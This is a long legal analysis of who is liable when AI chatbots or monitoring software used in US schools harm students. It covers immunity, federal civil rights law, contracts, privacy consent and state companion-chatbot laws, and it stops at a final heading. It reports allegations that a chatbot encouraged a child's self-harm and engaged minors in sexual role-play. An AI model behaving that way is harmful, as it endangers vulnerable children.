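Districts weaken the defense that a harm happened off campus when they argue in other cases that a school account is always on campus. In Marana, Arizona, monitoring software called Gaggle flagged a student's draft email to a teacher about his grade, and his parents sued the district. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, argued in a brief in the case that treating all use of school laptops and cloud services as "on campus" would give students no reprieve from school authority. If a district wins a discipline case on that theory,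 a family could quote the district's argument in an injury suit.

Districts can also be sued for monitoring students too much. AALRR's *Constitutional Challenges to AI Monitoring Systems in Public Schools* describes a lawsuit alleging that one district's software flagged and deleted student journalism and mistook students' art and photographs for indecent images. The plaintiffs say the monitoring violated their free speech rights and their right against unreasonable searches.

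### Immunity in California and North Carolina

A California school district may be immune even if it was careless, because state law makes a public body liable only where a statute says so. The statute most useful to families makes a district liable for its employees' negligence, so a family has to identify what an employee did wrong, rather than simply accuse the district of carelessness. In *C.A. v. William S. Hart Union High School District* (2012), which concerned a counsellor accused of sexually abusing a student, the state Supreme Court confirmed that a district can be liable for administrators who carelessly hired or supervised the abuser.

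California public employees are immune from liability for discretionary decisions, and the district shares that immunity. Courts apply it to basic policy choices but not to the routine work of carrying them out. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), an official placed a violent teenager in a foster home without warning the foster mother, and the teenager attacked her. The state's Supreme Court held that the failure to warn her was not immune, even if the decision to place him there was. By the same reasoning, a school board's vote to adopt an AI tutor is probably immune, but a technician's failure to turn on its filters probably is not. Whether immunity covers a principal's failure to tell parents about a known risk is arguable.

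A family must also normally present a written claim to a California district within six months of the injury. If a child misses that deadline, the district must accept a late claim when the family applies within a year.

School boards in North Carolina are also immune by default, but a board can waive its immunity by buying liability insurance. The waiver extends only as far as the coverage. If a policy pays up to $1 million, the family can recover no more than that from the board, and if the policy excludes the kind of harm that occurred, the board remains immune.

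Many North Carolina districts have belonged to a shared fund, the North Carolina School Boards Trust, instead of buying a commercial policy. In *Lucas v. Swain County Board of Education* (2002), the state's Court of Appeals held that membership in the trust was not insurance and so did not waive immunity. Two children with identical injuries in neighbouring counties could therefore get different results because one district bought insurance and the other joined the trust. The board's insurance documents would be one of the first things a North Carolina lawyer asked for.

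Families can sue staff personally, though few employees could pay a large award. North Carolina courts treat principals and superintendents as public officials, who are immune for discretionary decisions unless they acted maliciously or corruptly. Teachers generally do not have that protection.

### Bad teaching and the teacher protection statute

Most courts refuse to hear claims about bad teaching, so a suit against a school over a poor AI tutor would probably fail. This refusal goes back to *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), in which a California appeal court rejected a negligence claim by a young man who said he had graduated from high school able to read only at about a fifth-grade level. The court reasoned that educators disagree about how to teach, that a child's progress depends on many things outside school, and that such lawsuits could overwhelm public schools.

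The decision did not bar claims for deliberate misrepresentation, and it does not cover physical harm or the failure to respond to a crisis. A district would still try to extend the decision. If an AI tutor encouraged a student's eating disorder during a health lesson, the district might argue that the family was really complaining about the lesson. The family should describe its claim as one about safety.

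It is less clear whether *Peter W.* would also protect a vendor. A vendor is a business, not a public school, but a court would have the same trouble deciding what the student would otherwise have learned. A district that paid for a promised improvement in test scores has a better claim than the student, because it can sue for breach of contract.

The Paul D. Coverdell Teacher Protection Act (2001) also gives individual educators a federal defence. In states that receive federal education money, it protects teachers, administrators and school board members from liability for ordinary negligence when they were acting lawfully within their jobs to maintain order or discipline students. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct, and it does not protect the district itself. A teacher who missed something on a student's screen while controlling a noisy class might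 qualify, but the Act's wording does not easily cover a decision to assign a chatbot for homework.

### Claims under federal civil rights law

State immunity does not block suits under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money. But the Supreme Court held in *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998) that a school owes damages only if an official with the power to address the harassment actually knew of it and responded with deliberate indifference. *Davis v. Monroe County* (1999) applied the same rule to harassment by other students, which must also be severe and pervasive enough to deprive the victim of an education.

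Title IX could therefore help a girl whose classmates used an AI tool to make sexual images of her, if the principal knew and did little about it. It would probably not help the family at Delevan Drive unless the school had kept the software in use after parents complained. Even a student who wins may not be compensated for emotional distress, because the Supreme Court ruled out such damages under two similar statutes in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), and many lower courts have applied the ruling to Title IX.

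Section 1983, the civil rights statute that the Texas parents are using against Google, fits public schools better, because they plainly act with government authority. But under *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from harm by private parties, and courts have mostly refused to make an exception for children who must attend school. Many courts do make an exception where officials created or increased the danger. In *Armijo v. Wagon Mound Public Schools* (1998), a federal appeal court let such a claim proceed against school staff who had sent a suicidal boy home without telling his parents.

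A family suing over a chatbot could argue that the school created the danger by requiring the laptop. The family would need to show far more than carelessness, generally conduct that shocks the conscience. To sue the district, it would also need to trace the harm to a district policy or custom. Federal courts have treated California's school districts as part of the state since *Belanger v. Madera Unified* (1992), so families cannot sue them for damages under Section 1983. North Carolina's districts do not normally have that protection.

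### The internet-filtering condition

The Children's Internet Protection Act (2000) requires schools that accept federal discounts on internet access to use technology that blocks obscene images, child sexual abuse images, and images that are harmful to minors. "Harmful to minors" means sexually explicit pictures without serious value for them. These schools must also have an internet safety policy that includes monitoring what students do online.

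The blocking rule covers "visual depictions", a phrase that doesn't depend on who made the picture, so an explicit AI-generated image should count just as a photograph would. A chatbot's text falls outside the rule, even if it is sexual or encourages self-harm. The Delevan Drive pictures were probably too mild to count, and in any case a filter that blocks websites may never check a picture that an approved site creates.

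School boards can go further, because the Act lets them decide locally what other material is inappropriate. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at the monitoring company Lightspeed, told Teen Vogue for *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges* that the Act requires schools to monitor activity on district devices. The Act does mention monitoring, but it expressly does not require schools to track the internet use of identifiable students. A teacher walking around the classroom might be enough. A family therefore cannot easily use the Act to prove that a school should have bought software that reads a child's messages.

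Families cannot sue under the Act and could at most offer a violation as evidence that the school was careless. A school that violates the Act may have to repay its discounts.

### What a claim over Emma's alerts would need

A claim against Emma's school or its monitoring vendor would begin with the software, which was allegedly still sending alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. Updating a contact list is routine work, so the family could probably prove carelessness. Proving that the carelessness did any damage would be harder because, on the lawyers' own account, the former counsellor passed on the alert of 17 March and Emma's father reached her in time.

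The family would need evidence of earlier alerts. Emma began her "Funeral" document on 13 February, 32 days before the alert her parents heard about. If the software flagged it during those weeks but sent the warnings to a former staff member, her parents could argue that she would otherwise have had treatment a month sooner, and claim for the harm the delay added. If the software sent nothing before 17 March, the outdated contact list probably did not matter, and the question would be why the software missed the document.

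The parents would next have to overcome North Carolina's immunity rule by finding insurance that covers the claim. They would also face a 2020 state law that requires schools to adopt a mental health plan, including a procedure for students at risk of suicide, but shields schools and their staff from damages over how they carry out the plan unless they were at least grossly negligent. Leaving a safety system set to alert a former employee for most of a year might be gross negligence, particularly if someone had complained about it.

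The monitoring vendor does not have governmental immunity, but its contract was with the school, not Emma. Many courts accept that a company can owe a duty of care to someone outside its contract if it took on a service meant to protect that person. The vendor would argue the school controlled the contact list. Emma's parents might reply that safety software should prompt a school to confirm its contacts at least once a year and detect when nobody opens its alerts.

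North Carolina is also one of the few states where a plaintiff's own carelessness can defeat a negligence claim completely. But the state presumes that a child between seven and fourteen cannot be negligent. The school would have to overcome that presumption with evidence about Emma, which would be difficult with a severely ill 13-year-old.

### How a company could blame the school

Google would owe less because of the school's mistakes, even though the parents have not sued the school. If California law applies, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain, distress and similar losses, which are likely to make up much of Emma's claim. Jurors can assign a percentage of fault to someone who has not been sued. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), California's Supreme Court let a manufacturer reduce what it owed by an employer's share of fault, although the law protected the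 employer from the suit. If a jury awarded Emma $5 million for distress and put 30% of the blame on the school and the rest on Google, Google would pay $3.5 million and the family might never collect the other $1.5 million.

Under North Carolina law, by contrast, a defendant who contributed to an injury can generally owe the full damages, and must then try to recover a share from the others. Persuading the judge to apply North Carolina law could therefore hurt Google as well as help it.

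Google will have a hard time arguing that this school left AI Mode on, because Google gave schools no way to turn it off. Google has a better argument about the misdirected alerts.

LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January as the start date for Google's new defaults. Blaming a school will be easier after that. A district that then turns the AI on should record what it knew and what it was told it would lose by refusing, because this evidence would move some of the blame back to Google.

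### Indemnities, caps and age limits

The district, the vendor and the developer can agree among themselves who pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, as when a vendor agrees to pay if a family sues the district over the vendor's AI tutor. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another, such as how much of a loss the district can pass on to the vendor. Neither binds a student who never agreed to the contract, so a cap does not reduce what the student can win from the vendor in an injury suit.

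Suppose a district pays $40,000 a year for an AI tutor, and a court orders it to pay $2 million to an injured student. If the contract caps the vendor's total liability at one year's fees, and the cap applies to the indemnity, the district recovers $40,000. A district's lawyer should therefore ask for an exception to the cap for injuries to students, and for an indemnity that covers generated output, because one limited to copyright or data breaches would not cover the student's claim.

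Developers' standard terms tend to protect the developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 business terms, the company promised to indemnify customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but not against claims that ChatGPT had injured someone. Customers promised to indemnify OpenAI for claims over the applications they built. If a child were injured, a small tutoring company that had built its product under those terms could owe money to both the child and OpenAI.

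Age limits can have a similar effect. Google's 2025 terms for developers who use Gemini through its programming interface barred them from putting it in services aimed at or likely to attract under-18s. A vendor that ignored the rule would have broken its contract, and Google could say that it never agreed to the use that caused the harm. That defence weakens if Google knew what the vendor was selling, especially if Google promoted the product to schools. Anthropic, by contrast, let business customers build products for minors in 2024 if they added safeguards, so any dispute would probably be about the vendor's safeguards.

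Some contracts protect the company more than the school. IXL Learning, which sells practice software to schools, makes each school promise that "you have the authority to provide consent on behalf of parents" when it collects data from children under 13. If parents later object, the company can say that the school broke its promise. Many states limit a public body's power to indemnify a private company, but a promise about facts can shift some of the same risk to the school.

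Kentucky's Breathitt County school district, one of more than 1,600 that sued social media companies over harm to students, settled with Google in May 2026, shortly before trial. Google agreed to pay $2.01 million. The lawsuit was about YouTube, but the district also gave up claims against Google that it has now or "may in the future have" over students' use of other products, including Gemini for Education, Google Search and Chromebooks. Boninger (2026) obtained the agreement through a public records request and reports its terms in *Taken for a Googley Ride*.

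Boninger, who works at a university centre that studies education policy, urges other districts to refuse such terms. Her concern about future students is fair, but the release covers only the district and those who might claim on its behalf, so an injured child's own claim should survive. The district is in a worse position, because if a family sued it over something Gemini wrote, it might be unable to make Google share the cost. More districts may soon have to decide whether to accept such terms. Bloomberg reported in November that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay districts about $3 billion, though the other terms are not yet public.

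### When the vendor or its insurer will not pay

A vendor's indemnity protects a school only to the extent that the vendor can pay. The Los Angeles school district approved a contract worth up to $6 million with AllHere, a small education company, for a chatbot called Ed that would guide students and parents. The district launched it in March 2024. By June, AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district had switched the chatbot off after paying about $3 million. AllHere entered bankruptcy that summer to close and sell its remaining assets.

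No student was reported to have sued over Ed. If one had, the district could have claimed under any indemnity only as one of many creditors, and might have recovered almost nothing. A large developer is more likely to be able to pay, but a district that buys from a vendor usually has no contract with the developer.

Districts can reduce the risk that a failed vendor leaves them uncovered by requiring the vendor to hold insurance that names the district on the policy, since the policy can still pay after the vendor has failed. However, insurers are becoming more cautious about covering AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses for policies from January 2026 that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. One version excludes bodily injury, so a policy containing it might not pay for a suicide linked to a chatbot. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer,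 drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies. A district can ask for a policy without these exclusions, probably at a higher price.

In North Carolina, a school board waives immunity only to the extent of its insurance coverage. If its insurance policy excluded AI claims, the board would be immune from those claims, so the student's family would lose its claim against the school and the board would bear no loss.

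### Can a school consent for parents?

Companies sometimes argue that the school agreed to their terms on the parents' behalf, an argument that began with privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, said in 1999 that when a school authorises collection, a company may presume the school has the parents' consent.

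*Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission* (2024) quotes FTC staff guidance from 2020, under which a school can consent only if the company uses the information for a school-authorised educational purpose "and for no other commercial purpose". The company must still tell the school what it collects and respect parents' other rights under the law, as the law firm Taft explains in *Simplifying Classroom Consent*.

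In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this exception into its regulations. It argued that schools would struggle to get consent from every parent in a class, and that one refusal might force a teacher to abandon a tool or run two lessons. But the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) left the proposal out because it might have conflicted with changes the Department of Education was planning to its own rules on student records. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), the FTC will keep enforcing the law in schools under its existing guidance. Schools can therefore still consent to educational uses of data, as K-12 Dive reported, but they rely on guidance that a court need not follow.

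Courts have read the exception differently. New Mexico sued Google in 2020, alleging that it used its school software to gather children's data for commercial purposes. Google answered that schools had obtained the parents' consent, and the federal court dismissed the case, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*. The law firm ZwillGen quotes Judge Nancy Freudenthal's view that a school could act as an intermediary even when the company also had another commercial purpose. That view is hard to reconcile with the FTC's guidance. Google later settled with the state for $3.8 million.

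A student sued both Google and the Fremont school district in California over a remote-learning platform. In *M.K. v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his privacy claims against Google.

Parents of four public school students brought a broader class action against Google in April 2025. Government Technology's *California Parents Sue Google, Alleging It Tracks Students* reports that they allege Google builds a digital "fingerprint" of each child and uses the data to develop and sell products. Google called the allegations false and said it required schools to obtain parents' consent where necessary. But in court, Google said it needed no consent from parents because it had the schools' consent, and that COPPA preempted the state claims, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students'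 data* (2025). MLex's *Google can't rely on schools to get consent to collect student data* (2025) reports that the parents called this a "radical position". Law360's case page, *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025), lists no report of a decision on the motion.

Google has sometimes succeeded in arguing that federal law preempts state claims. In a 2022 Illinois case over face and voice data from school Chromebooks, a judge held that COPPA displaced the state's biometric privacy law but left open a claim under a state law on student data, according to IAPP's *Google may still face penalties after BIPA violation claims dismissed* (2022). Microsoft is now making a similar argument. Four students in Spokane accused it in a proposed class action of profiting from their data. In November 2026, the company asked a Washington state court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the students had no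 reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*.

In March 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco let the main privacy claims continue against PowerSchool, which stores student records for many large districts. PowerSchool had argued that students could not expect privacy because the law lets schools share data with contractors. Judge James Donato replied that students can expect schools and their contractors to use the data for genuine educational purposes, Local News Matters reported.

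None of these decisions would let a company treat a school's consent to data collection as consent to injury. COPPA would not have applied to Emma anyway, because she was 13. The decisions matter to injured students mainly because companies have tried to extend school consent to the rest of their terms.

### The IXL arbitration dispute

In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, three mothers from Kansas sued IXL in 2024 over its use of their children's data. IXL argued that the parents had to take their claims to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, because their school districts had accepted terms of service that included an arbitration clause.

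*Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why a vendor would rely on the school. The vendor's users are children, who have limited capacity to make contracts, and checking that each consenting adult is a parent costs money and reduces use of the product.

In November 2024, the trial judge, Rita Lin, refused to order arbitration. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed with her on the main point in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026). Under California law, a company cannot prove that a school was the parents' agent by relying on the school's own statement that it was. The statement in IXL's terms also covered only data collection. The judges added that COPPA does not make schools the parents' agents for arbitration, a reading the FTC had supported.

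But the court sent the case back on another question. The mothers' complaint discussed IXL's terms in detail and stated that their children used the platform. Under California law, someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a deal, knowing its terms, can become bound by it. Judge Lin had thought that keeping a child in a public school that used IXL was not a voluntary choice. The Ninth Circuit put the burden of proving this on the parents. It pointed out that the legal duty to buy car insurance does not invalidate the insurance contract, and that Kansas requires children to attend school but not to use IXL.

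The comparison seems weak because a driver can choose among insurers, while a nine-year-old uses whatever program the teacher assigns. But the parents will have a chance to show that they could not realistically avoid IXL. The lower court must also determine when each parent learned of the terms and whether their children kept using the software afterwards.

Miller Nash's *Ninth Circuit Makes Arbitration Easier*, written for businesses, predicts that such questions about each parent will make class actions harder. That is plausible, although the decision is unpublished and does not bind other courts. The ruling also favors parents who never look at the terms. Emma's parents say they did not know that she had access to Gemini, so they could hardly have accepted any terms for it by letting her continue. The parents in the Texas class action know about Gemini and still have children in schools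 that use Google's products. If a company in Google's position had terms that required arbitration, it might argue that such parents accepted them by letting their children continue. The parents could answer that they are suing to get their children out of the arrangement, which is poor evidence that they accepted it.

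## State laws on chatbots and minors

Since 2025, state legislatures have been adding chatbot rules to older injury law, and some of these rules let an injured child sue a company that violates them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Most of the laws that passed cover companion chatbots, so to sue under them, a family usually has to show that the school's software is a companion chatbot.

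### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and several other states have copied parts of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

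The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information. It also excludes video game characters that can only discuss the game, and voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

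If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct statements that the child should engage in sexual conduct. That last duty might not cover text-based sexual role-play like the conversations alleged in *Garcia*.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. A company with millions of young users and very few referrals could be asked in court to explain why the number was so low.

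Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A missing break reminder gives a child no claim unless it led to harm. But the family does not have to prove that the chatbot is a product or that the company was careless, and can still bring other claims.

### Which school software counts

The words "capable of" make the definition broad. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that a system can fall under it without being designed for companionship, if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. They expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

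An AI Overview probably falls outside the definition because it answers a query without holding a conversation. AI Mode comes much closer to meeting it. Emma's parents are suing Google under SB 243, and the facts they allege suggest they will argue that a system a child confides in thousands of times a month is capable of meeting social needs, even if it does so badly.

Google will probably reply that AI Mode is a search tool that falls under the exclusion for productivity and analysis of source information. That exclusion covers only a bot "used only" for those purposes, and Emma used it for something else. Google could answer that "used" must mean "offered", since otherwise one lonely user could make any research tool count as a companion. A judge might accept this, although the legislature could have written "designed", as Oregon's legislature later did.

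If AI Mode kept nothing from one session to the next, Google can argue that it did not sustain a relationship with Emma because every conversation started afresh. Her lawyers have a good answer if she could reopen an old conversation and continue it.

Google may do better by pointing out that Emma lives in North Carolina. California courts presume that the state's statutes do not apply to events elsewhere, a presumption the state's Supreme Court applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Her parents can respond that Google is an operator because it offers AI Mode to Californians, that the self-harm rule protects "users" without mentioning where they live, and that Google made its design decisions in California. The parents in the Texas class action also rely on SB 243, which allows the kind of court order they want, but only the California children in that case clearly qualify.

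If the law does apply, Google can hardly deny knowing that Emma was a minor, because she used a school account. According to the EdTech Law Center, she also wrote "i am a teen" to the chatbot. It will be harder to prove that Google broke the self-harm rule, because the law requires an operator to maintain a protocol but does not expressly require it to work every time. The parents would have to show that Google's safeguards were too weak to count as a protocol for preventing such content.

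Whether a chatbot law covers a homework tutor depends on how the tutor behaves. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the bill became law, warned that the bill could cover "study buddy" chatbots that support students emotionally, encourage persistence and keep up a dialogue. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, also thinks the definition may cover tutors. A tool that only makes quizzes from a teacher's documents has a good claim to the source-information exclusion, but the claim is much weaker for a tutor with a name, a cheerful personality and a memory of each pupil's worries.

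A district that gives pupils a chatbot also "makes it available", so a family might try to sue the district as an operator. But an operator must be a "person", and California courts often read that word in statutes to exclude public bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that school districts could not be sued under a law on false claims for public money because they were not "persons". The vendor is therefore the more realistic defendant.

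### What $1,000 a violation comes to

SB 243 does not define a violation, so the minimum damages depend on how a court counts violations. Emma's father intervened on 17 March, the 76th day the law was in force. Her December conversations do not count because they took place before the law took effect.

Suppose a court found that Google had broken three duties by having an inadequate protocol, sending no break reminders and giving no warning about suitability. The minimum would be $3,000 if the court counted one violation for each duty, $76,000 if it counted one for each day, and $2 million if it counted each harmful reply and her lawyers proved 2,000 of them.

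In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person deceived rather than one for each false statement. Applied to SB 243, that method would give one child $1,000. But the court was interpreting a different law, and SB 243's duty to send a reminder every three hours suggests that an operator can violate it many times with one user. Gluck notes that it is also unclear how long a pause must be to reset the three-hour clock.

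A family receives the minimum or its actual damages, whichever is greater. A family that proved 76 violations and $50,000 in therapy bills would receive $76,000. The minimum matters little to a badly injured child whose actual damages might reach millions. It is more useful to a child whose harm is real but hard to measure in dollars, especially because the company must also pay reasonable legal fees if the family wins.

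### The 2025 veto and Adam's Law

SB 243 was the milder of two bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025. The other, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not have harmful conversations, such as ones encouraging self-harm. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it could stop children from using AI at all.

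In 2026 the legislature tried again with SB 1119, a bill that lets children use chatbots but regulates what they encounter. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, also wrote this bill, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, was a co-author. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records that business groups opposed the bill as too burdensome, while some children's advocates wanted it stronger. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026) shows Maria Raine at an event that day holding a photograph of her son Adam, for whom the legislature named it Adam's Law.

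Operators must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, sets out the default settings for children. The chatbot does not carry memories between conversations, with some leeway for those aged 16 and over. It sends no push notifications and limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct, including trying to diagnose a child, discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health problem, and encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot.

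Several of these resemble what Emma's parents allege. The law came too late for her, but another child in California in a similar situation could cite a specific prohibition.

Under Adam's Law, an operator that determines a child is in imminent danger of suicide must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. School accounts often have no linked parent, and the law has no provision for alerting the school. An operator could therefore comply by showing the child a button to call the 988 crisis line, without telling any adult who knows the child.

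The right to sue is also narrower than under SB 243. A child must have suffered actual harm, emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and there are no minimum damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

On 1 January 2027, Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, but most of the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. During those six months, California law will not require break reminders every three hours, although the self-harm protocol stays in force.

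The repeal could also hurt families already in court. Under *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a claim that exists only because of a statute generally ends if the legislature repeals the statute without preserving pending cases. Google could use this rule against any part of Emma's claim that rests on the repealed duties. Her lawyers could argue that Adam's Law replaced those duties with stronger ones rather than abolishing them, but they would be safer relying on the self-harm protocol.

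### How other states compare

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. All twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to AI and to maintain a protocol for suicidal users (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to bots that simulate human conversation, even if the bots cannot sustain a relationship, so they could cover an AI tutor more easily than California's law could.

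The table compares California's two laws with four from other states. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Are educational tools exempt? | Duties towards minors | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | No | For known minors, AI disclosure, three-hourly break reminders and measures against some sexual content | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
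| California, Adam's Law (2026) | The same chatbots, with most duties only if children are allowed | Only those that colleges provide | Time limits, parental controls and measures against 14 kinds of conduct | Children who suffer actual harm, and public prosecutors |
| New York, first law (2025) | Systems that simulate a sustained human relationship | No specific exemption, but it excludes research and technical tools | None specific to minors | The attorney general |
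| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | Systems that simulate companionship by remembering users, raising emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue | Yes, if the software operates solely for education | If the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, break reminders and limits on sexual or manipulative replies | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Yes, if narrowly tied to the curriculum and without open-ended companionship | Hourly AI disclosure and limits on sexual or manipulative replies | Injured people, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
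| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Mental-health chatbots | Outside the law unless they offer therapy | None specific to minors | State consumer protection officials |

The exemptions for education probably would not cover a general chatbot on a school account. The exemption in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies to software operating "solely" for education, and Gemini also answers questions about subjects such as holidays and relationships. But Gemini might not meet the bill's main definition anyway, which requires a system to remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.

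Washington's chatbot law lets a judge triple the damages up to a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But families would sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which compensates injury to "business or property", and Washington's Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that this does not include personal injury. Unless courts read the chatbot law differently, a child who had a breakdown could recover a subscription fee but not the cost of treatment.

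New York has since gone further. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that a law signed in October 2026 bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. The law also requires age checks and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut's law is close to the bill Newsom vetoed. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot was capable of certain harmful interactions. Public Knowledge would object to this rule, but it helps injured families because they would not need to identify a safeguard the company left out.

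Under New Hampshire's law, in force since January 2026, chatbot providers can be liable for endangering a child, and affected people can sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) describes the law as covering systems that "knowingly" facilitate or encourage self-harm, sexual activity, drug use or violence. Software does not know things in the ordinary sense, so a family would probably have to prove what people at the company knew.

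In some states, whether a chatbot is a separate app could affect whether a law on chatbots and minors covers it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Except in Georgia, the bills exempted chatbots that are part of another service, as AI Mode is part of Google Search. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Some of the bills allowed only the attorney general to enforce them.

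Some of these exemptions became law. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that chatbot laws enacted in 2026 in some states exempt most of the popular chatbots. Others failed, and Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Where such an exemption applies, a pupil harmed by ChatGPT might have a claim under the chatbot law, while one harmed by AI Mode on a school laptop might not.

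### Laws on AI in the classroom

A few states have passed laws specifically for classrooms. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists three from early 2026, covering generative AI in education (Idaho), classroom technology (Utah), and the use and safety of AI in instruction (Virginia). Such laws mostly concern how schools use the technology, so a family would be more likely to cite a violation as evidence that a school was careless than to sue a chatbot company over it.

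California's September package lets families opt out of school laptops, Associated Press reported. That gives parents some of the control the Texas class action seeks, but it may also help companies, because Google could argue that a family who kept the laptop had a choice. A parent would answer that a child without one may struggle to do the classwork. Google's argument will be weak where parents did not know the laptop had a chatbot.

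### When a company calls its product safe for schools

Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, which can apply to a chatbot whether or not it counts as a companion. New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about the safety of its platforms and had used unconscionable practices that exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience, as Nhando explains. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, which equals 75,000 violations at the Act's maximum of $5,000 each.

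Meta said it would appeal. In April, Nhando reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also intended to seek court orders requiring real age verification, changes to Meta's algorithms and an independent monitor. Those orders could affect children more than the penalties do.

A state could bring a similar case against a company that sold a chatbot as safe for schools. It would need a specific promise that investigators could test, such as a claim that the chatbot detects signs of self-harm and alerts staff. The state would then compare that promise with what the company knew. New Mexico's Act covers misleading statements that a company makes knowingly, so an internal test showing that the chatbot missed most signs of crisis would be valuable evidence. Published ratings of the product could also help show what the company knew.

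Like the states suing OpenAI, it would not have to prove that the chatbot injured a particular child. Section 230 and the First Amendment would give the company little protection.

The unconscionability claim also fits schools, because pupils cannot easily refuse what their school assigns. Nhando calls schoolchildren the technology industry's most captive population. Google would answer that it deals with districts, whose staff can evaluate software and read a contract. This is less convincing when a feature reached pupils before their principal had heard of it.

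Families would have more trouble using these laws themselves. New Mexico lets private plaintiffs sue over a loss of money or property, and California's main unfair competition law has a similar requirement. A family whose school got the software free may have lost neither, while a district that paid for the tutor would find it easier to prove a loss. Adam's Law also bars families from suing under California's unfair competition law over violations of Adam's Law.

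### Whether the laws cut children off

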